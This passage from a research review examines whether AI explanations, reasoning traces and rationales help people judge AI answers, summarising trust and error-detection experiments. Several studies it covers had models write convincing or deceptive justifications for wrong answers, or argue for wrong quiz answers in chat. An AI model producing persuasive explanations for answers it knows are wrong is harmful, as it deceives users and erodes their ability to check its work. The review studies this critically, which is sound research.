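The argument fits some of the evidence. Reputation does affect how intelligent people think a model is, and success at one task can raise expectations about another. However, people seldom generalise between unrelated questions, which suggests that the fallacy of composition has limits. Lack and colleagues also cite evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. People may skip the link because the question doesn't matter much to them, so this doesn't show that they regard the summary as an authority.

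Experiments that vary explanations mostly measure whether people accept the AI's answers. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), showing an AI's reasoning raised people's agreement with the AI by one to four percentage points. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people gave ChatGPT's numerical estimates more weight when an explanation came with them, but less when the explanation suggested that the estimate might be poor, which suggests they were still judging what they read.

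Lack and colleagues concede that reasoning traces don't necessarily increase deference, but they still conclude that asking models to give users reasons "should be actively discouraged". That goes further than their argument supports. If people defer mainly because of what they have heard about AI, hiding the reasons would leave most of the problem in place and remove something readers could check.

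### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied a model's rationale and then asked people whether the model understands a physical situation. A good experiment would use two models that explain the ice puzzle equally well but differ in how many new puzzles about floating objects they can solve. Each participant would see one model's answer to the ice puzzle, either alone or with its rationale. The text would appear after the same wait and at the same speed in both conditions, and participants would not know the model's name.

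Participants would then rate how strongly they agreed that the model understands why things float, and predict how many of ten new puzzles about floating objects it would solve. They would make the same kind of prediction for ten questions about shadows and ten about errands like the car wash. The researchers would also have given these questions to both models.

If the rationale raised the number of correct answers people predicted about floating objects equally for both models, it would have led people to credit both with more understanding without helping them tell which understood more. If predictions rose only for the stronger model, the rationale would contain information about understanding that readers were using. If predictions also rose for questions about errands, that would show that an explanation about ice makes people expect common sense about cars. And if people agreed more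 strongly that the model understands but predicted the same number of correct answers, they would be using "understands" to mean something other than answering more questions correctly.

The experiment would need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a shift of half a puzzle, if people's predictions typically differ from the average by about 2.5 puzzles. The researchers should also repeat it with wrong answers, using both the ice puzzle, where many readers would miss the mistake, and the car wash, where nearly everyone would see it.

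## Do written rationales make people accept wrong answers?

Written rationales usually make people accept more wrong answers, but they also make people accept more right ones, often by about the same amount. Researchers have tested this by giving people a model's answer either alone or with a short written explanation. Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning the researchers chose the answer first and then had a model justify it.

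### Trivia with and without reasons

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 American adults answer trivia questions with help from a fictional chatbot, Theta. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (about half does).

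Each participant answered eight questions and saw Theta's answer before giving their own. Theta was right on four of the eight, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. Some of its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation by ChatGPT, some with three web links, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

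| | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, as expected for questions that most people get wrong. Someone who already believed that most South Americans live in Brazil would agree with Theta's wrong answer without relying on Theta. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

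Averaged over the conditions with and without links, explanations raised agreement by about 7 percentage points when Theta was wrong and about 9 points when it was right. For wrong answers, the increase was 8.7 points with links and 4.6 points without, though the smaller increase could be chance. Explanations clearly increased overreliance, but they hardly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the discrimination score d′, which was close to zero with and without explanations.

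Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses had explanations but no links, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, 65 per cent of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask one, compared with 28 per cent of those who saw an explanation.

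By contrast, links on their own raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't open any, though people who clicked may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so bad links might well have led people to accept more wrong answers.

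Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 per cent of the time when it didn't. This suggests that some readers check what they read. Still, most accepted the contradicted answers, and their rate of agreement isn't clearly lower than the 73 per cent for wrong answers with no explanation. The contradictions also arose by accident, in only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

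### Longer text and more confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how strongly people believed a model's answers, rather than whether they agreed with them. Each of 301 people read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions and were right on 55 and 50 per cent of those in the pool, respectively. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions and was right on 63 per cent of those in the pool.

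Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities inside the model. To score discrimination, they used the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = P(a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one)

Both answers in this formula are picked at random, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. These people were also badly calibrated, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. The models' confidence evidently contained information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

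That experiment had no answer-only group, so it can't show what the explanations added. A second experiment came closer. Some people saw a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and others saw the same kind of statement with a short justification or a long one, typically about 60 to 115 words. People were more confident in answers with a short justification than in bare ones, and most confident in those with a long justification. But the extra text didn't appear to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, a measure of that ability, was 0.57 for bare statements and 0.54 for long justifications, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference.

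The second experiment was hard for readers because the models' explanations were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure regardless of the models' actual confidence. Readers who took "I am not sure" at face value would often have been misled. The instruction to sound unsure also led to some physics errors. One question was about what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but its long unsure version added that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible if they are stuck together. This might reasonably have made a reader doubt GPT-3.5's grasp of collisions, even though its answer was right.

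Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as those where the wording was "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and more accurately distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No participant saw matched wording throughout, so this is a simulation. Readers who learned that "I am not sure" was reliable might do better still.

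But matching the wording didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell an answer was doubtful but didn't know which other option to choose. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Doubt would be more useful with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the glass will overflow, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other.

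### Predicting incomes and grades

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and decided whether that person's income was above a threshold, or whether a student had passed a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 72 to 76 per cent of the time for incomes and 67 to 69 per cent for students. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

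People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive did no better, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, and they also made people slower to decide. None of the explanations detectably changed how often people were right.

It may seem odd that people followed a fairly good model more often without becoming more accurate. The change in accuracy depends on where the extra acceptance falls:

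change in accuracy = p × ΔH − (1 − p) × ΔF

Here p is the share of predictions that are right, and ΔH and ΔF are the changes in acceptance of right and wrong predictions. If p is 0.7 and both kinds of acceptance rise by 5 percentage points, accuracy rises by 2 points. Accuracy would stay the same only if acceptance of wrong predictions rose 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

People who saw only the predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Adding explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. This is only suggestive evidence that the explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and with 80 people per style of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a two-point gain in accuracy.

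### Explanations written for wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude defend wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. People rated how convincing each wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
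|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large, and even that one is hard to interpret. The "before" ratings should have been about the same for all three models, since people were judging the same wrong answers without having read anything. Instead, they differed by up to 0.78, which is more than any explanation added. The people who rated GPT-4's answers may have been harsher at the start. The study also had no group that rated the answers twice without reading an explanation in between.

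Raters gave GPT-4's explanations 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.68 for factual correctness, although every explanation supported a wrong answer. The explanations apparently consisted mostly of true statements. But many of the answers weren't very wrong, because Ajwani and colleagues deliberately chose ones they considered only slightly worse than the right answer and skipped some of the more concrete questions. For example, one question asks what the government sometimes has too much of, and "trouble" counts as a wrong answer, so accepting it is only a small mistake. The experiment also had no explanations for right answers, so it can't show whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

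In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate how true 20 news headlines were, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, so about 70 per cent of the total effect came from the verdict alone.

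Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were more persuasive. The comparison uses the size of the change in either direction, and someone who already leans towards the truth has more room to move away from it. For example, a person who rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can go up by only one point but down by three.

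Readers did sometimes notice bad logic. Explanations for false headlines were less persuasive when their reasons wouldn't have supported the verdict even if true, but there was no clear difference for true headlines. Mistakes like the one about the car wash involve this kind of bad logic, since each reason is true but none supports leaving the car at home.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also had 610 people judge trivia. One of its printed examples labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. These labels are backwards, because flight recorders are bright orange. If the analysis used the same labels, it counted anyone who learned the right colour from that explanation as deceived.

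In *When AI Persuades*, a study of more than 200 people, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that participants trusted misleading explanations of wrong answers about as much as ordinary explanations of right ones. Misplaced trust was greatest on harder tasks and in subjects that depend on facts, such as medicine, and lower in mathematics and law. People may judge explanations better when they can follow the logic themselves. But comparing the two kinds of explanation doesn't show how much people would have trusted the answers without any explanation.

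Readers can push back in a live conversation, and the results are less one-sided. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to two-option quiz questions. People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. These participants got 82.4 per cent right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one.

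These gains and losses nearly cancel out, leaving an average of 68.8 per cent. If choosing the answer that Claude favoured counts as acceptance, d′ is about 1.06 both for people working alone and for people talking to Claude. Claude moved people's answers a lot in both directions but didn't change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues compared talking to Claude with getting no help at all, so their results don't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

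### When discrimination gets worse

The table compares what adding an explanation did in the experiments that had an answer-only condition or a rating before the explanation.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, trivia | Accepted more | Accepted more | About the same |
| Steyvers and colleagues, exams and trivia | More confidence overall | More confidence overall | About the same |
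| Marusich and colleagues, incomes and grades | Accepted somewhat more | Accepted more | Possibly worse |
| Ajwani and colleagues, common sense | Not tested | More convincing | Unknown |
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | Beliefs moved towards the truth with or without reasons | Beliefs moved further from the truth | Unclear |

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, however, post-hoc explanations raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones, so readers became somewhat better at telling the two apart.

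The type of task may explain part of this variation. Readers can sometimes check a step in an explanation of an exam problem, but they usually can't do this with an income prediction, because sensible reasoning can still lead to a wrong prediction. A middle-aged graduate with a good job, for example, may happen to earn less than expected. Explanations of such predictions give readers more reason to agree but little help in deciding when to disagree.

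The effect on readers' accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and people did best when they saw links and no explanation. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates, their accuracy would have been 63 per cent with the answer alone, 69 per cent with links, 72 per cent with an explanation and 74 per cent with both. Current models answer trivia much more reliably than Theta did, so explanations of this kind probably help more often than they harm. They would still do harm when the model is wrong, and people may be even less inclined to check for mistakes once a model has a good record.

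### From trivia to floating ice

None of these tasks is a very good substitute for physical common sense, but trivia is fairly close to the ice puzzle. Many readers don't know whether the glass will overflow, and a few plausible sentences could convince them of an answer. The main difference is that readers can work through the ice puzzle or test it with a glass of water, but they can't reason their way to a fact like the population of Brazil.

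Headlines are a weaker comparison because readers can rarely work out whether an event took place, and their politics may affect what they believe. Income prediction is weaker still, because a wrong answer about one person's income may be bad luck, whereas a wrong answer about the ice means the argument is flawed.

The car wash question differs because nearly everyone already knows that a car has to be present to be washed. Kim and colleagues avoided questions that most people could answer, so their results probably overstate how often a good paragraph would persuade someone to walk. But people can know the decisive fact and still not use it. Many of Theta's readers accepted answers that the figures in front of them contradicted, and more than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's survey chose to walk without a chatbot encouraging them to.

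People who feel confident about everyday physics may be almost as likely as others to accept wrong answers about it. In the GPT-3.5 experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at judging the model's answers. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Both studies relied on self-ratings, and people tend to overrate their understanding of how things work, so real expertise might still protect them.

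These experiments also show little about whether people think the AI understands. Danry and colleagues asked people about the AI's ability in a questionnaire on trust, but they used the answers to see whether trusting people were easier to sway, not whether explanations made the AI seem more capable.

In a separate part of their study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they thought of its responses. Nine believed the text showed, at least to some extent, how ChatGPT had reached its answer, several of them because it set out the steps. Three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. The nine participants' belief was about faithfulness, and someone could hold it while thinking that ChatGPT had only copied the steps from somewhere.

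In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought of Theta in general. They had told participants that Theta was connected to the internet, so someone who rated its paragraph about Brazil as highly as possible might have thought only that Theta was good at looking things up.

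## Do reasoning traces help readers find errors?

Reasoning traces may help readers find errors a little, but the most direct test is too small to settle the question. Because a trace comes before the answer, it can contain doubts, false starts and slips that a text written to defend a fixed answer would leave out. Readers might treat these as warnings, but they might also be impressed by how much work the trace shows.

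### Problems the readers couldn't solve

Palod and colleagues compared all the main kinds of rationale on maths, physics and chemistry problems from the Indian entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who should know the terms used in a solution but be unable to produce one. People who could solve the problems wouldn't need the rationales, so including them would dilute any effect.

Each participant saw eight problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were chosen at random from a larger pool. The wrong answers were R1's own mistakes, so the traces beside them were also genuine. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants, who received $3 plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

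| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgement accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Post-hoc explanation, one-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The d′ scores, which measure how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, are calculated from the paper's acceptance rates. The paper doesn't report them.

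In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces accepted 75 of 100 right answers, compared with 58 of 96 for people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted wrong answers at about the same rate (54 of 100 and 52 of 96). Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's judgement. Their results don't support this conclusion about traces, because a merely persuasive text would raise acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones.

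Two of the paper's supporting claims are also wrong, because they credit only two-sided explanations with effects that were not unique to them. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. All four kinds of rationale brought false trust below its level with the answer alone, though two-sided explanations brought it lowest, to 40.9 per cent. A footnote attributes the high false trust in answers shown alone to people's limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge a bare answer. If so, the rationales gave them some basis for judging it.

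### Better judgement or more agreement?

There is a real difference between traces and two-sided explanations, but it lies in how readily people said yes. Signal detection theory has a separate score for this, the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models, gives the usual formula:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers accepted. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting. The value of c was −0.18 with the answer alone and −0.19 with two-sided explanations, but −0.39 with traces and −0.42 with one-sided explanations. So traces made people more inclined to accept answers, as Palod and colleagues say. They also seem to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by about as much as two-sided explanations did.

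Whether traces or two-sided explanations are more useful depends on how often the model is right. When half of R1's answers were wrong, people were equally accurate with either. If R1 had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates observed, their accuracy would have been 72 per cent with traces, 66 per cent with two-sided explanations and 59 per cent with the answer alone. If it had been right only 10 per cent of the time, their accuracy would have been 55 per cent with two-sided explanations and 49 per cent with traces. Two-sided explanations would also be better wherever accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

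These results come from about 200 judgements per condition. The gain in d′ from traces is 0.42, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, and the interval for two-sided explanations is nearly identical. Both intervals include zero, and both were calculated as if each person's eight judgements were independent, which they probably aren't.

Palod and colleagues report one regression in which people judged more accurately with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). But their plain comparison of the same two groups gives a gain of 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The plain comparison is probably more reliable, because the regression's interval is narrower than so few judgements would normally allow. The regression also found practically no difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and traces, so if it is evidence that two-sided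 explanations help, it is nearly as strong evidence that traces help.

If traces do carry information, it is unclear what readers noticed in them. R1's traces may have been more hesitant or longer on problems it got wrong, so readers could have suspected an error without following the maths. One result fits this guess. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7 per cent with the answer alone and 58.9 per cent with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0 per cent with the answer alone and 63.6 per cent with the trace, though that group was small.

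### Traces that seem helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the model's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached that answer. Their ratings fit the view that traces persuade readers. The counts in this table were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Reader's view of the trace | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgement accuracy |
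|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 86.7% | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 55.8% |
| Not helpful | 35.6% | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 66.7% |

When readers found a trace helpful, they accepted 84 per cent of the wrong answers and 89 per cent of the right ones, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong. They were better at this when they found the trace off-putting. The 11-point difference in accuracy between the two kinds of trace could be due to chance, but the difference in acceptance is far too large for that.

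People judged the answer before they rated the trace, so the ratings don't show that a helpful-looking trace caused them to accept the answer. They had a reason to call the trace helpful if they had just accepted the answer, and unhelpful if they had just rejected it. Asking for the rating before showing the answer would have separated the trace's effect on the verdict from the verdict's effect on the rating.

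The ratings also differed between kinds of rationale. Readers found 83.0 per cent of one-sided explanations helpful for seeing how the model had reached its answer, compared with 72.4 per cent of two-sided ones, 64.0 per cent of summaries and 56.5 per cent of traces. This order is odd because R1 wrote the traces on the way to its answer, while a different model wrote the one-sided explanations without information about how R1 had reached it. Traces aren't dependable records either, though. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), small models gave invalid traces with 31.6 per cent of their correct answers to the hardest problems.

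*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Separate groups rated R1's traces, summaries of them, and post-hoc explanations. Median agreement that the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps was 3.33 for the traces, 4.26 for the explanations and 4.54 for the summaries. Readers thought the summaries had fewer gaps than the traces, even though a summary leaves out most of the trace. They also found the traces the most tiring to read, and may have felt that steps were missing when they were only hard to find. If readers judge completeness by how smoothly a text reads, they will have trouble noticing when a smooth text leaves out something important.

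### The errors readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this by planting flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote sound reasoning for each situation. The researchers left some of it unchanged and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

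Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
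| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

If reporting an error counts as a hit when there is one and a false alarm when there isn't, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for inventions and 0.75 for missing steps. Readers could evidently find errors, but they were about half as sensitive to missing steps as to contradictions or inventions.

The verdict affected what readers reported. Half of the verdicts went against the judgement of the people who had originally labelled the scenes. When the verdict matched the label, 4 per cent of readers reported an error in unaltered reasoning and 31 per cent noticed a missing step. When it didn't, the figures were 27 and 48 per cent. Some of that 27 per cent may not be false alarms, since it is reasonable to suspect reasoning that ends in a moral judgement you reject. But people also seem to recheck the reasoning when the verdict looks wrong. Advice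 to walk to the car wash would prompt most readers to do this, but the claim that the melting ice will make the glass overflow often wouldn't, because it sounds plausible.

The trust question was about similar judgements in future, so it comes closer to measuring whether readers attribute understanding to the model than their acceptance of a single answer does. Contradictions lowered trust by 0.90 points and missing steps by 0.37. Readers who missed a flaw rated their trust at 3.12 on average, almost as high as for unaltered reasoning, while those who reported one averaged 1.99. Noticing the flaw may have lowered their trust, but people who already distrust AI may also look harder for mistakes. A person can also distrust a system's moral judgement because they dislike its values, without doubting that it understands the scene.

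### What a confident tone does

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the texts sounded. Hedged texts used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely", and confident ones used "definitely" and "without doubt". Readers reported errors in 50.4 per cent of the hedged texts, 47.0 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of the confident ones. Trust and agreement hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers scrutinise a text less.

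That may be partly wrong, because these percentages seem to include the unaltered texts. The percentages average 46, close to the average over all four kinds of reasoning (48) and well below the average over the three flawed kinds (58). Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording might make readers less likely to report errors in any text without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. However, the effect was largest for missing steps, so false alarms probably don't explain all of it.

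### Is the car wash answer the same kind of error?

The flaw in the usual car wash answer is also an omission, since it never mentions that the car has to get to the car wash. The study doesn't show that about 60 per cent of readers would miss this, partly because it used moral scenes.

Park and colleagues removed steps that had supported the verdict. A reader who silently filled the gap would recover the original, sound argument, and they acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Accepting such reasoning is often sensible. But in the car wash answer and the ice puzzle, where the missing fact is that ice shrinks as it melts, filling the gap shows that the verdict is wrong.

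Readers might notice this sort of omission more easily, because nearly everyone knows what a car wash is for. But it might also be harder to notice, because the short distance is a reason to walk and the argument seems to need no other premise. No experiment appears to have compared how well readers notice the two kinds of omission.

Omissions are common, at least in reasoning about moral scenes. They were the most frequent flaw in the ordinary reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six models. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to count the flaws, and human reviewers agreed with it on 92 per cent of a sample.

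Readers also can't simply hand the checking to another model. The six models were given the same flawed texts as the human participants, and they caught 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions but only 30 to 68 per cent of omissions. When prompted to look specifically for missing premises, they caught 90 per cent of omissions but also objected to half of the unaltered texts. Every explanation leaves something out, so a checker told to look for gaps will find them. Deciding which gaps matter is difficult, and in the car wash example it requires the same knowledge that the original answer failed to use.

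### Does the layout matter?

Readers might find errors more easily if the reasoning were better organised. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six formats on 50 people recruited in classes at their university. GPT-5 wrote all the texts, and each participant worked on either school arithmetic, questions that require combining several facts, or logic puzzles. For the error-finding task, the researchers planted a single wrong calculation or false premise in some texts, and participants had to pick out the faulty step.

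| Format | What the reader sees | False alarms | Found the faulty step | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer with no requested steps | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain chain of thought | Steps in order | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Majority vote | One chain, with the agreement among five attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the plan carried out | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
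| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered in turn | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subquestions but are better at checking plain chains of thought. The evidence for the preference is weak, since the gap between 26 and 22 per cent is two people. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, sometimes with a planted error and sometimes without, so the difference between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent probably reflects the answers of a few people.

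The rates for finding the faulty step differ more, but not consistently with how structured the format is. Least-to-Most is highly structured, and its rate was nearly as high as the plain chain's. The majority-vote format is a plain chain with a score attached, yet its rate was 22 points lower than that of the chain without a score. Each format came from a different prompt, so the texts also differed in wording and length, which may explain as much as structure does.

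Readers' preferences are still a poor guide to how well they will check. The format that most people liked best was among the worst for finding the faulty step. But readers most often chose Least-to-Most for locating errors, and they did locate them well in it, though they also saw errors that weren't there. On a separate problem, they said they would rely most on the plain chain (4.04 out of 5), and they also caught the most errors in that format. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people were most easily fooled by the texts they trust most.

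A larger experiment found that layout can help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 people solutions to school maths problems and asked them to find any faulty step. With ordinary text, the detection rate was 73.5 per cent. It was 80.6 per cent when readers could click through highlighted steps, 82.5 per cent with a version resembling computer code, and 85.6 per cent with a diagram linking each quantity to the next. People using the diagram were also about seven seconds faster per problem.

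This is a cleaner test of layout because only the presentation of the reasoning changed. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained an error, so a suspicious reader would do well, and the detection rates are little evidence about false alarms. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the planned and subdivided formats did worst on false alarms, so the two sets of results are compatible. More structure could make people more likely to flag a step, whether or not it is wrong.

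Two smaller findings are consistent with the maths experiment. Felder and Miller (2025) found in *ReTrace* that people understood long traces more accurately and with less effort when they saw them as interactive visualisations instead of raw text. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), people rated traces divided into self-contained steps as more useful and easier to use than ordinary ones. These ratings need some caution, because preference had little to do with performance across the six formats.

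The gap in this research is whether readers notice missing steps. Lim and colleagues planted none, although participants could choose "missing reasoning step" as a description of what was wrong. Zhou and colleagues included them as one of nine kinds of error. In arithmetic, a diagram has an obvious advantage because it can show that a total depends on a number nobody worked out. But a diagram of the car wash argument would connect every box, from the short distance and the saved fuel to the advice to walk, and still leave out the car.

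## When do explanations help, and for whom?

Explanations can help a lot when readers can check them against something in front of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations had a large benefit for verbal logic and none for visual puzzles. The verbal logic result is the best evidence against the idea that fluent text always makes people too trusting.

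### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

The visual puzzles were grids of shapes with one panel missing and eight possible answers. In the first experiment, 27 master's students worked on up to 16 of them. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 per cent to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further after the explanation, when it was 48.8 per cent. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first and 3.61 after the AI's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

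These figures combine written explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with heatmaps from a different model, so they don't show the effect of the text alone. Nobody took a third look at a puzzle without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may come from having looked longer. The students rated their confidence in their own answers, rather than their opinion of the AI.

The second experiment put 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each group ten hard puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students who saw written explanations agreed with 84.2 per cent of the AI's right answers, but when the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer and chose the right one only 16.2 per cent of the time. Students who saw the AI's probability for each option did so 37.5 per cent of the time. That difference could be due to chance, and the groups saw different puzzles.

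The verbal questions came from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each with help from GPT-5, which got six right.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
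| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

GPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points, and the students who saw them were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60 per cent. These students agreed with more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones (38 of 80, up from 22), so the explanations did more than persuade. They still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

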